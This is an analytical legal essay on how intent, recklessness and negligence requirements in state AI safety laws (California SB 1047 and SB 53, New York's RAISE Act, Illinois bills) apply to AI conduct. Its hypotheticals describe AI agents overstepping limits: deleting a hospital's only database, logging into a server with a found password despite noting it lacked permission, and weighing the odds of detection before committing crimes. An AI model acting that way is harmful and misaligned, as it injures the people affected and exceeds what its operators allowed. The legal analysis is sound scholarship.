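# Applying intent, recklessness and gross negligence requirements to the conduct of AI systems

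## The clauses and the mental states they name

A crime-analogy clause is a provision in an AI safety law that counts harm done by an AI system if a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime. Suppose a hospital group asks an AI agent to cut the group's cloud storage bill over a weekend. An agent is a model that can operate software and take many steps without asking anyone, and nobody watches this one. It deletes a database that it has labelled a duplicate. The database was the only copy, so infusion pumps in forty hospitals lose their dosing limits, and by Monday more than a hundred patients have died or suffered serious injuries. Whoever applies the clause has to decide whether a technician who made the same deletion would have committed a crime.

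The deletion alone does not settle that. A technician who wanted patients to die has committed a very serious crime, while one who checked the database carefully but was misled by a false label has probably committed none. Criminal lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires its mental element, or *mens rea*. Courts infer a human defendant's state of mind from words, conduct and circumstances. When an AI agent is involved, it is unclear whose mind the court should make inferences about, or whether there is one at all. No court appears to have ruled on such a clause yet.

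### The open wording

The early versions of the clause refer to mental states and do not list specific crimes. The oldest is in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered an AI model that acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", causes death, great bodily injury or loss of property, and does something that "would, if committed by a human, constitute a crime" under the state's Penal Code. The crime had to require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", or consist of soliciting or aiding and abetting such a crime. Both houses passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that succeeded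 it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it (bill S6953-B), uses the same mental-state words. Its test of autonomy is stricter, because the model must act with "no meaningful human intervention". If a hospital employee had approved the agent's clean-up plan with one click on Saturday, the case would still fit California's "limited" oversight fairly well, but under New York's wording the two sides could argue about whether the click was meaningful.

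Two bills in the Illinois General Assembly vary the clause. HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, keeps "gross negligence" and requires "limited human intervention". SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, has "intent, recklessness, or negligence", without "gross", and uses the clause instead to shield developers. A developer that did not "intentionally or recklessly" cause a critical harm is not liable for it, provided that the developer published and followed a safety protocol and published a transparency report.

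SB 3444 therefore uses mental-state words in two ways. In the definition of critical harm, they identify crimes that a human in the model's place would have committed, and in the shield, they describe the developer's own state of mind. A wide reading of the clause gives developers more to guard against under the other three bills, but more harms to be immune from under SB 3444. A developer's lawyer and a victim's lawyer would therefore each have reason to argue the opposite of what they would argue in New York.

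### The named crimes

Enacted law has since moved to a closed list of acts. California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Its definition of catastrophic risk, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers two kinds of conduct by a model that no human is meaningfully overseeing: cyberattacks, and anything that would be "the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense" if a person did it.

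New York adopted the same list when it replaced its original RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Her memorandum, which DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes, objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This objection was to the whole act, not specifically to the crime-analogy clause. The original act came into force on March 19, 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and Hochul signed the replacement on March 27, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. If both dates are right, the open wording was law in New York for about eight days. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible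 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (bill S8828), repeals the earlier article, adopts California's four crimes and postpones the effective date, so neither wording should bind developers in New York before 2027.

Illinois came third, with SB 315. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text the first chamber sent to the second) has the same list word for word. Two law firms describe the final act slightly differently. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists murder, assault, extortion and theft, while DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds fraud. This may be loose paraphrase, since theft by false pretense is a kind of fraud, but anyone whose case depends on whether fraud is listed would need to check the signed act.

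None of these three state laws keeps the open wording. Illinois enacted SB 315 as its frontier AI law, so HB 3506 and SB 3444 are best treated as proposals unless the legislature's records show later action.

The change narrows the clause. An unintended killing that falls short of murder could count under the open wording, but under the closed list it counts only if it fits assault or another listed category. The mental-state problem remains, because each of the four crimes has its own mental elements.

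Cyberattacks are the exception, because the current definitions count them without any comparison to a human criminal. A person judging a hacking incident may therefore never need to ask what a human would have intended. But New York's text does not define "cyberattack", and the word "attack" arguably implies some intent, which an agent that crashes a server by mistake would lack.

All of the clauses apply only to very large harms. The table gives the thresholds and where each text stood in October 2026.

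| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Legislature, SB 1047 | "mass casualties", with no number | at least $500 million | Vetoed |
| New York State Senate, original RAISE Act | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | Replaced in March 2026 |
| Illinois General Assembly, HB 3506 | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | Proposal |
| Illinois General Assembly, SB 3444 | 100 or more | at least $1 billion | Proposal |
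| AGORA, California SB 53 | more than 50, in a single incident | more than $1 billion, in a single incident | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York State Senate, amended RAISE Act | as in SB 53 | as in SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 | as in SB 53 | as in SB 53 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage in California or New York. Cooley noted in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to preempt the state laws, but that the California and New York statutes remain in force until Congress or the courts act.

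### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

None of the four open-worded bills defines intent, recklessness or negligence, so the reader has to take definitions from criminal law. The usual starting point in the United States is section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and law professors, published it in 1962. In a real case, the state's own code controls. New York's Penal Law follows the Model Penal Code closely, but California's much older Penal Code does not.

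The Model Penal Code has four levels of fault, which one example can illustrate. A roofer throws a broken tile off a roof, and it kills a woman in the alley below.

The roofer acts with *purpose*, also called direct intent, if killing her is his conscious object. He may want her dead because he hates her, but he also acts with purpose if he bears her no ill will and her death is only a means to collecting on her life insurance.

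Now suppose that he wants only to clear the roof by five o'clock. He sees a street market filling the alley below and tips a whole pallet of tiles over the edge. He would be glad if everyone got out of the way, but he is aware that a death is practically certain. That awareness is *knowledge*, which lawyers also call oblique intent.

For *recklessness*, a much smaller chance of harm is enough. The roofer knows that people sometimes use the alley, thinks of this, and throws the tile without looking. In the Code's words, he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The risk must be unjustifiable because people often take substantial risks for good reasons. Throwing a tile to smash a window and free a child from a fire is different from throwing one to save a trip down the ladder. Disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave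 in the same situation.

*Negligence*, the lowest level, requires no awareness of the risk. The roofer has never thought about the alley. He should have, and his failure to notice the risk is a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. If he had looked, shouted a warning and failed to see one person in a doorway, her family might win a civil lawsuit, but the lapse would probably be too small for a criminal conviction.

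Proof of a higher level of mental state also satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Purpose or knowledge is enough for a crime that requires only recklessness, and purpose, knowledge or recklessness is enough for one that requires only negligence. Someone applying a clause that covers crimes of gross negligence may therefore not need to settle whether an agent intended a result, provided that the conduct fits an offence at the lowest level.

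The three terms in the bills do not exactly match the Code's four. "Intent" covers purpose, but whether it also covers knowledge varies between states and between crimes. It makes more sense to read it as covering both, because if it meant purpose alone, the clause would count crimes of purpose and crimes of recklessness but leave out crimes of knowledge, which fall between the two.

"Gross negligence" has the opposite problem, because the Code's plain "negligence" already requires a gross deviation. In a state that uses the Code's definition, SB 3444's "negligence" might cover the same crimes as HB 3506's "gross negligence". Or it might also cover minor offences for which ordinary carelessness is enough. The text of SB 3444 supports either reading.

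In the hospital example, the argument would probably be about recklessness and gross negligence, since nothing in the facts suggests that the agent intended to harm patients. Recklessness would depend on whether anything in the agent's logs or internal processing represented, before the deletion, the chance that the database was live. If nothing did, the remaining question would be whether a careful technician would have checked.

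### Who applies the clauses

Developers are the first to apply these clauses, often before anything has happened. The current laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", and a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits such risks. Its staff therefore have to ask what a model might do without supervision and whether that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. At that stage the conduct and any mental state behind it are hypothetical, and most of the evidence will come from tests.

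After an incident, the same people have to decide again, and quickly. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materializes is a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. The deadline is 15 days in California, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three states require disclosure within 24 hours. On each state's reporting form, developers have to give the reasons the incident qualifies. In New York, the 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a qualifying incident has occurred, so a compliance officer may have to take a position on mental elements within days, with only some logs and no ruling from a judge.

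Auditors have a smaller role. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, according to DWT. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the framework and transparency rules, not whether a particular incident resembled a crime. But if a developer read the clause so narrowly that its framework ignored whole categories of conduct, an auditor would probably raise the problem.

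The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and, in Illinois, to the Attorney General as well as the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. New York's office has the most room to settle how its law applies, because the amended RAISE Act authorizes it to adopt rules implementing the statute. Cooley finds no similar authority in California's law. A New York regulation on how to judge the mental elements of an AI system's conduct would be the quickest official answer, though it would bind only in New York and a court could still review it.

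Courts are the last to apply the clauses. In New York, for example, the Attorney General can bring a civil action for penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A judge would most likely have to interpret the crime-analogy clause in a case about something else, such as a developer's failure to report an incident because it had decided that no human would have been guilty of a crime. Because the action is civil, the state would ordinarily have to prove its case on a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) rather than beyond reasonable doubt.

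The duties and penalties fall on developers, and the AI system is not tried, convicted or sentenced in any of these proceedings. A developer is defined as a "person", which in the New York State Senate's text covers individuals, companies and other groups of people, while an AI model is defined as a "machine-based system". A finding that a model's conduct would have been theft if a human had done it determines what the developer had to assess, disclose or report. It does not require anyone to regard the model as a thief. The New York act also expressly allows the developer to argue that some other person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm.

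## Finding the offence and its mental elements

Anyone applying a crime-analogy clause must first name a crime. No one can say whether an agent's conduct was "criminal" in general, because each crime has its own elements (the facts a prosecutor must prove), and different elements of the same crime can require different mental states.

Suppose that California law applies to the hospital agent and that the candidate crime is murder. Under the standard jury instructions of the Judicial Council of California (2025), which makes policy for the state's courts, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant's act caused a death and that he had "malice aforethought". Express malice is an intent to kill. Implied malice needs no such intent, but it has four parts:

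1. The defendant did the act intentionally.
2. The natural and probable consequences of the act were dangerous to human life, meaning that death was highly probable.
3. He knew at the time that the act was dangerous to human life.
4. He deliberately acted with conscious disregard for human life.

A technician who typed the delete command did so intentionally. Whether death was highly probable depends on what infusion pumps do without their dosing limits, not on what he thought. But if he believed the database was a duplicate, he did not know that deleting it endangered anyone, so a murder charge would fail.

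Involuntary manslaughter, the next crime down, covers a lawful act that someone does in an unlawful manner, with criminal negligence, and that causes a death. The instruction describes criminal negligence as acting "in a reckless way", which is misleading because the defendant does not have to be aware of the risk. The Judicial Council's instructions separate murder from involuntary manslaughter by whether the defendant was aware of the risk to life and consciously disregarded it. The technician might therefore be guilty of manslaughter. The hospital agent's deletion might then count under SB 1047, which covers that crime, but probably not under SB 53, which does not list it.

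It makes sense to start with the most serious crime that fits and work down, writing the required mental state next to each element. If the agent did harm by failing to act, such as by ignoring an alarm from the pumps it was monitoring, the list also needs to include a legal duty to act. California law punishes a fatal failure to act only if the person had such a duty. A nurse on shift would have one, but a visitor in the corridor would not.

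The clause may also limit which codes the offence can come from. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) counts only crimes "specified in the Penal Code", and many California crimes are in other codes. Reckless driving, for example, is in the Vehicle Code, so if an agent sent a fleet of trucks through red lights, its conduct would have to match a Penal Code crime such as vehicular manslaughter. SB 3444 in Illinois refers to any "criminal offense".

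### Seven offences in three states

The table gives the mental states for seven offences. The California entries for murder and manslaughter follow the jury instructions, and the rest summarize the sections shown, which legislatures sometimes amend. The table leaves out felony murder, whose mental element comes largely from another felony, such as robbery or arson.

| Offence | California (Penal Code) | New York (Penal Law) | Illinois (720 ILCS) |
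|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | Intent to kill, or knowledge that the act endangers life plus conscious disregard for life (§§ 187–188) | Intent to kill, or recklessness about a grave risk of death with "depraved indifference to human life" (§ 125.25) | Intent to kill or do great bodily harm, or knowledge that death is certain or that death or great bodily harm is strongly probable (5/9-1) |
| Assault | General intent, plus knowledge of facts that make force against someone probable; no injury needed (§ 240) | Intent to injure, recklessness, or criminal negligence with a weapon or dangerous instrument; injury needed (§ 120.00) | Knowledge: knowingly making someone reasonably expect a battery (5/12-1) |
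| Extortion | Intent to obtain property or another benefit through force or fear (§ 518) | Intent to deprive the owner or appropriate the property, by instilling fear (§ 155.05) | Called intimidation: intent to make someone act, or not act, by threatening them (5/12-6) |
| Theft by false pretense | Intent to deceive the owner into handing over property (§§ 484, 532) | Intent to deprive the owner or appropriate the property, by deception (§ 155.05) | Knowing deception, with intent to deprive the owner permanently or knowledge that this will probably happen (5/16-1) |
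| Involuntary manslaughter or criminally negligent homicide | Criminal negligence (§ 192(b)) | Criminal negligence (§ 125.10) | Recklessness (5/9-3) |
| Reckless burning | Recklessness (§ 452) | Intent to start the fire, recklessness about the damage (§ 150.05) | Recklessness (5/21-1) |
| Unauthorized computer access | Knowledge (§ 502) | Knowledge (§ 156.05) | Knowledge (5/17-51) |

New York's entry for burning needs a separate line for each element because the offence requires intent to start the fire but only recklessness about damaging the building. A man who lights a bonfire beside a barn, aware that the barn may catch fire, has both mental states.

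### Crimes that require only knowledge

In all three states, knowledge is enough for the offence of unauthorized access, but the clause's open wording mentions only intent, recklessness and gross negligence. Suppose an agent finds a former employee's password in an old email, records in its notes that it has no permission to use the account, and logs in to a supplier's server to copy a price list. Read literally, the clause would exclude this crime but include a death that someone caused through gross negligence without noticing the danger.

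The literal reading has some support in New York. Section 15.00 of the Penal Law lists four culpable mental states: intentionally, knowingly, recklessly, and with criminal negligence. A lawyer could argue that the legislature knew this list and left "knowingly" out of the original RAISE Act on purpose. But the act uses "gross negligence" where the Penal Law uses "criminal negligence", and its three terms are the same as those in California's SB 1047. The drafters probably took them from that bill, so the omission is weak evidence of what the New York legislature intended.

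California law makes almost no distinction between intent and knowledge. Section 20 of the state's Penal Code requires every crime to combine an act with either intent or criminal negligence. Crimes that require knowledge must fall under one of the two, and they fit better under intent.

Elsewhere, reading "intent" to include oblique intent fills only part of the gap. It covers knowledge of a result, such as a death, but not knowledge of a circumstance, such as the agent's knowledge in the price list example that it had no permission. A better solution is to treat the three terms as a minimum, so that the clause covers any crime that requires gross negligence or something worse. Crimes of knowledge would then be covered, because knowledge ranks above recklessness. Most courts would probably read the clause this way, but a future bill could avoid the argument by adding the word "knowledge".

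### General intent and strict liability

California courts divide crimes of intent into two groups. A crime of specific intent requires an aim beyond the prohibited act, such as keeping stolen property. A crime of general intent requires only that the defendant meant to do the act. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 252. Union of Act and Intent* (2024), a criminal jury instruction, gives battery as an example of general intent.

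"Intent" in SB 1047 is better read as including general intent. On that reading, the clause covers a very large part of the Penal Code, because most crimes require the offender to have meant to do something. If "intent" meant only specific intent, the clause would exclude assault with a deadly weapon, which courts treat as a general-intent crime. In *People v. Hurtado* (2017), which the legal research service Alexi excerpts, an appeal court found no error in a trial where the jury received the general-intent instruction for that charge. The clause would still cover firing a gun in a grossly negligent manner, and it would make little sense to include that crime while excluding a deliberate attack.

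The mental element still matters under the wide reading. An agent in charge of a warehouse robot may swing the robot's arm "intentionally" every few seconds, but if the arm breaks a worker's ribs, this general intent is not enough for assault. The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Williams* (2001) that the defendant must actually know the facts that make force against someone probable. For the robot, those facts would include that a person was standing in the arm's path. According to notes for judges reproduced by the legal database FlawFinder, a court must not rely on the general-intent instruction when a crime also requires "knowledge or malice", even if the crime is labelled a general-intent crime.

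Implied-malice murder is such a crime. In *People v. Cleaves* (1991), which Alexi also quotes, the court described it as a general intent to do the act together with knowledge and conscious disregard of the risk to life. Anyone who relied on the label "general intent" would miss the knowledge and conscious disregard, which are the hardest part of the crime to prove against an AI system.

Strict-liability crimes do not fit the open wording because they require no fault. If an agent running a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and poisons a river, California's Fish and Game Code punishes the discharge without proof of intent or negligence. The crime would not count under SB 1047, both because it requires none of the three mental states and because it is outside the Penal Code. A regulator could instead have tried the bill's category of "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which made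 no reference to crime.

### "Negligence" in Illinois

SB 3444 uses "negligence" where the other open-worded bills use "gross negligence", and the Illinois Criminal Code defines negligence. Under 720 ILCS 5/4-7, a person is negligent if he fails to be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and this failure is a "substantial deviation" from reasonable care. The preceding section, on recklessness, requires a "gross deviation". Since the legislature used different words in neighbouring sections, a substantial deviation is presumably smaller than a gross one. SB 3444 would then cover some crimes that HB 3506, with its "gross negligence", would not, though it would still not cover every small lapse that could lose a civil lawsuit.

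The practical difference may be small, because few serious crimes in Illinois rest on negligence, and even involuntary manslaughter requires recklessness. A technician who deleted the hospital database without realising the risk might be guilty of a homicide offence in California or New York. In Illinois, his conduct would have to fit some other crime, and it is hard to see which one it would fit.

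Where the wider word matters, it helps developers, because it brings more harms under the liability shield in the Illinois General Assembly's SB 3444. If a human could have done what the model did without committing a crime, the harm is not a "critical harm" under this part of the definition, and the developer faces ordinary liability. A developer sued over a hundred deaths would therefore want to prove that its model's conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it. The families' lawyers would have to argue that the model made an innocent mistake, and then show that the developer was still to blame.

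### Soliciting or helping someone else's crime

The open wording also counts "the solicitation or aiding and abetting of such a crime", both of which require a second actor. Solicitation is asking or urging someone to commit a crime, intending that they do so. Aiding and abetting is helping someone who does commit a crime, and the helper ordinarily has to know what that person is planning and intend to help. Section 20.00 of New York's Penal Law likewise refers to a person who "intentionally aids", and Illinois's 720 ILCS 5/5-2 requires an intent to promote or facilitate the offence.

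Suppose that a user asks a model when a jewellery shop changes its guards, and later robs the shop. The answer helped the robber, but for the model to fall within the clause, there would also have to be evidence that it had recognized the plan and answered in order to advance it. The Judicial Council of California says that failing to prevent a crime does not by itself make someone an aider. A model that read about the planned robbery in the user's email and did nothing would therefore normally fall outside the clause too.

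The helper does not always have to want the final harm. In California, someone can be guilty of aiding an implied-malice murder without intending a killing, if he knows that his conduct endangers life and consciously disregards that danger. Suppose a user who wants to frighten his neighbours asks an agent to order gas canisters for their stairwell. If the agent places the order to help him, and its reasoning shows that it knew the gas could kill people asleep upstairs, it does not matter that neither of them wanted anyone to die. Stopping halfway would not be enough for the agent to withdraw. A human helper who wants to withdraw must tell everyone he knows to be involved that he is withdrawing, and do everything reasonably within his power to prevent the crime.

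The second actor creates a problem for the rest of the clause. If that actor is the user, the user's instructions may amount to human oversight, in which case the model was not acting on its own. If it is another AI agent, it cannot legally commit a crime, so there is nothing to aid unless both AIs are imagined as humans. None of the open-worded bills addresses this problem.

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it do not mention solicitation or aiding. Aiding is probably still covered, because all three states treat a person who helps with a murder as guilty of the murder itself, so such help could "constitute the crime of murder". Solicitation is harder to fit into the list because it is a separate crime, complete even if the other person refuses.

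### What the four named crimes leave out

When New York replaced its open wording with a list of murder, assault, extortion and theft, the puzzle about "knowledge" no longer arose, because the clause didn't list any mental states. But the clause also no longer covered most crimes of negligence and many crimes of recklessness.

Theft and extortion require some form of intent. An agent that double-charges a million customers because of a rounding error has not stolen from them, however careless the error was. If the signed Illinois act also lists fraud, as DWT reports, little changes, because fraud requires intent to deceive. Murder can be committed with a mental state slightly short of intent. Ordinary recklessness is not enough in New York, where the state's highest court held in *People v. Feingold* (2006) that "depraved indifference" is a separate mental state that the prosecution must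 also prove.

Assault is the exception. In New York, a person commits assault in the third degree, a misdemeanor, if he injures someone through criminal negligence with a "dangerous instrument", which can be any article readily capable of causing death or serious injury in the way he uses it. An infusion pump without dosing limits might qualify, although it is debatable whether someone who deletes a database is "using" the pumps that depend on it. If he is, the hospital agent's conduct could count as assault in New York even if nothing in its processing represented the danger. The same conduct would not be assault in California or Illinois, because both states require knowledge.

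The word "assault" causes a further problem in Illinois. Under the state's code, making someone expect a blow is assault, but the blow itself is battery, which is not on the list. Read strictly, the Illinois act would cover an agent that sent robots charging at a crowd but not one that injured sixty people without warning. A court might avoid this result by giving "assault" its everyday meaning, which includes hitting people. It could reason that the legislature copied the list from California, whose threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries only makes sense if assault can involve actual injuries. The New York State Senate's text also does not specify which definition of the four crimes applies, but a New York court would naturally start with the state's own Penal Law.

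None of the four named crimes covers the destruction of property. An agent might deliberately overheat the batteries in an empty warehouse and burn $2 billion of goods. That is arson, which the open wording would count. But it is not murder or assault, because nobody was hurt, and it is not theft or extortion, because the agent did not take the goods or threaten anyone. The incident could still count if the agent had evaded its developer's or user's control, which the current laws list separately, or if overheating the batteries was a cyberattack.

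The human comparison in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) does not apply to cyberattacks, because it begins only after the word "or" in "either a cyberattack or, if the conduct had been committed by a human". This is easy to miss, and Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, a law firm's summary of the New York act, groups cyberattacks with the other crimes, as conduct that would be a cyberattack "if committed by a human". A compliance officer relying on that summary might needlessly look for proof that the agent knew it had no permission to enter a server, which the computer-access offences require. SB 1047 had a similar rule, but only for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, so the human comparison would still have applied to an attack on a retail chain.

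## Deciding whose mental state counts

The elements of a crime specify which mental states it requires, but not whose mental state counts. In the hospital case, a finding of murder would require knowledge of the danger. One could look for that knowledge in the developer, the employee who set the task, the agent, or an imaginary technician who did what the agent did. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) raises the same problem for people who leave a controversial decision to an AI: "should we evaluate the human's mental state or the model's"?

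The crime-analogy clauses rule out the mental states of the developer and the employee, because the conduct that would have to be a crime is the model's. A developer's own state of mind matters only under provisions such as the liability shield in SB 3444. Under ordinary criminal law, prosecutors instead look for a human to charge. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). Crime-analogy clauses are meant for cases in which there may be no human in the safety driver's position.

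That leaves the agent and the imaginary technician, and there are four ways to read the clause:

- On the *category reading*, the mental-state words only select which crimes count, and nobody has to show anything about the model's mind.
- On the *imagined-human reading*, one asks what a human who did the same things in the same circumstances would have known and intended.
- On the *functional reading*, one infers the mental state from the model's own goal-directed behaviour and internal processing.
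- On the *objective reading*, one judges the conduct by what a reasonable person would have foreseen or intended, whatever went on inside the model.

A sceptic would say that none of the four can work, because an AI system has no mind.

### The claim that no AI can meet the clause

Mukherjee and Chang accept that an AI system can perform the outward part of a crime, such as breaking into a computer. But they write that an AI system, as a "non-sentient computational entity", "cannot possess the requisite *mens rea*". They apply this even to the lowest level of fault, because they read the gross negligence requirement in California's vehicular manslaughter law as presupposing a human driver. O'Keefe (2025) makes a similar point about legal duties in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, arguing that the law imposes duties on persons and AI agents are not persons, so telling them to follow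 the law is at present "an empty statement", like telling cows or rocks to follow it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) claims only that intent and *mens rea* "cannot be straightforwardly applied" to AI systems.

A developer's lawyer could argue that the open wording covers only crimes that require a mental state, and that the model has no mental states. Nothing the model does would then be such a crime, and the developer would have nothing to report.

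This argument would leave the clause with little or no effect, because the clause applies only to AI conduct and the argument says AI conduct can never match a crime with a mental element. Courts try hard to avoid such a result. In SB 1047, one of the four kinds of critical harm would have covered no cases. In SB 53, the reference to cyberattacks would still have effect, but the words "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" would be useless. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and contains no test for when a system has a mind. That omission would be strange if, as the sceptic could answer, the legislature was providing for future systems that do have minds.

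The argument also fails to account for the word "if". Suppose a village by-law fines the owner of any cow that does something that would be trespass if a person did it. The law of trespass still does not bind the cow, and nobody needs to determine the cow's mental state. O'Keefe's point about cows is correct, but the by-law works anyway, because it places the duty on the owner and treats the cow's act as if a person had done it.

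Suppose the by-law covered murder, and a cow trampled a child to death. Whether it would have been murder if a person had done it depends on what that person was thinking, which the by-law does not specify. The empty-clause argument defeats the sceptic, but it does not establish which of the four readings is right.

### The category reading

This reading relies on the grammar of the open wording. In the final text of SB 1047, the words "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" describe a crime, not what the model did. A sign that bans "vehicles that require a licence" excludes lorries but not bicycles, whether or not a particular lorry driver has a licence. In the same way, the mental-state words might only separate manslaughter from offences that need no fault, such as polluting a river. If the crime requires one of these mental states, a compliance officer only has to check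 that the model performed the outward part of the crime. The officer could do that within the reporting deadline, without settling any question about machine minds.

But causing death is only the outward part of manslaughter. The careful technician who was misled by a false label caused deaths but committed no crime. If the hospital agent had taken the same care, it is hard to see how its conduct "would, if committed by a human, constitute a crime".

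Defenders of the reading can answer that such cases will be rare, because the clause applies only to enormous harms that occur without much human oversight. They can add that including one by mistake matters little, since the developer only files a report it did not strictly owe. This is reasonable where the clause triggers reporting, but it fails for SB 3444 in Illinois, where including an innocent accident brings it under the liability shield and may leave the victims with no claim against the developer.

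The closed list is a bigger problem. SB 53 and the laws modelled on it contain no mental-state words to identify which conduct counts. They list murder, which can look exactly like involuntary manslaughter from the outside. If nobody has to show a mental state, "murder" means any killing, and "theft by false pretense" could include an honest mistake in a price list. A legislature that wanted to cover every death above the threshold could have written "death". Under the current laws, the category reading is therefore useful mainly as a first check. If the model did not perform the outward part of a listed crime, the inquiry can end there.

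### The imagined-human reading

This reading replaces the model with a human and keeps the other facts the same. It is the closest of the four to the words "if committed by a human". *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) uses nearly the same test. In its example, a founder starts a company with AI agents instead of staff and leaves them to work without oversight. The agents may take actions that would be civil or criminal wrongs "if taken by a human", and the paper argues that their behaviour will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status.

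The reading requires no theory of machine minds, and judges are used to inferring what a person was thinking from what he did. The reading works best when the conduct has only one plausible human explanation. Suppose an agent opens a bank account in a false name, moves customers' deposits into it and deletes the transfer records. A human who did all this would almost certainly have meant to keep the money.

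Other conduct, such as the deletion of the hospital database, is compatible with several states of mind, and referring to "a human" does not settle which one applies. Some of what agents do has no human equivalent. An agent might read nine hundred pages of manuals in a few seconds, or repeat the same insulin order forty thousand times because of a loop error. Deciding what sort of human would do that, and what he would have had in mind, more or less decides the case. A Rhode Island bill deals with this problem through a presumption.

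The choice of human is partly constrained, though, because he can be given the instructions, records and warnings that the agent had, and any account of his thinking has to fit them. Courts face a similar gap when a human defendant stays silent and all the evidence is circumstantial. The comparison is fair for instructions and warnings but less helpful for speed and memory, since a human defendant could not have read nine hundred pages in a few seconds.

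### The functional reading

The functional reading looks in the model itself for something that functions as intent or awareness. Its best support comes from the literature on law-following AI, a proposal to design AI agents so that they refuse to break the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose that because AI agents can understand laws, reason about them and try to comply, the law should treat them as "legal actors", meaning entities that have duties even if they have no rights. They do not propose making agents legal persons.

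"Law-Following AI" contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their users loyally and weigh legal penalties like any other drawback. A henchman decides whether to commit a crime based on how likely it is to be caught. If an agent's reasoning contained that calculation, it would seem perverse to ignore it and speculate about the mental state of an imaginary employee.

In practice, it is sometimes also necessary to judge the agent separately from the people around it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, point out that an AI system may behave "much more culpably than its principal", for example by using criminal means to carry out an innocent request. Under employment law, an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if that conduct was wrongful. As O'Keefe et al. note, anyone who wants to extend this rule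 to AI agents must therefore first be able to call the agent's behaviour wrongful. They also argue, in a passage quoted in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), that the law of agency assumes that agents have their own obligation to obey the law. Without that assumption, people could profit by leaving the harmful parts of a job to their agents.

All of this concerns what the law should be. It shows that judging an agent's own conduct could make sense, but not that the California legislature required it.

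Mukherjee and Chang use a system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for care. Evidence of goal-directedness can come from the reward function, the score that training teaches a system to increase. If developers reward a system for getting around copyright protection, that is direct evidence of specific intent to infringe. If they reward it for maximizing user engagement "at all costs" and it produces harmful content, that looks more like recklessness or negligence. Evidence of foresight can come from risk scores and logged warnings.

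Mukherjee and Chang are sceptical about machine minds, and they use their stand-ins for a machine's mental state to establish the fault of the people who built it. Someone who applies the method to a crime-analogy clause has to assess the machine itself, and two parts of the method do not transfer well. A reward function shows what the developers trained the system to do, but many of the incidents that these clauses address will involve an agent doing something else. Mukherjee and Chang also count as foresight the "embedded knowledge" that a model picks up from its training data. That may be a fair basis for saying what its developer ought to have known. But if it counted as the model's own awareness, nearly every accident would be reckless, because a large language model's training data covers nearly every danger. A doctor who learned about a drug interaction as a student, but does not think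 of it when prescribing, is not consciously disregarding it.

The functional reading can also favour the developer. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by the company Cruise dragged a trapped pedestrian along the road. According to the investigations that Mukherjee and Chang summarize, the car's sensors had detected and tracked her, but its software misclassified the collision and did not recognize that she was pinned underneath. The car then carried out a routine manoeuvre to pull over. On the functional reading, this looks like a mistake of fact, because the system had registered the pedestrian but not that she was under the car. One injury is far below the threshold of any clause, but the case shows that a system's records can sometimes show precisely what it did or did not represent. A language model's records are usually harder to interpret than those of a driving system that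 sorts collisions into labelled types.

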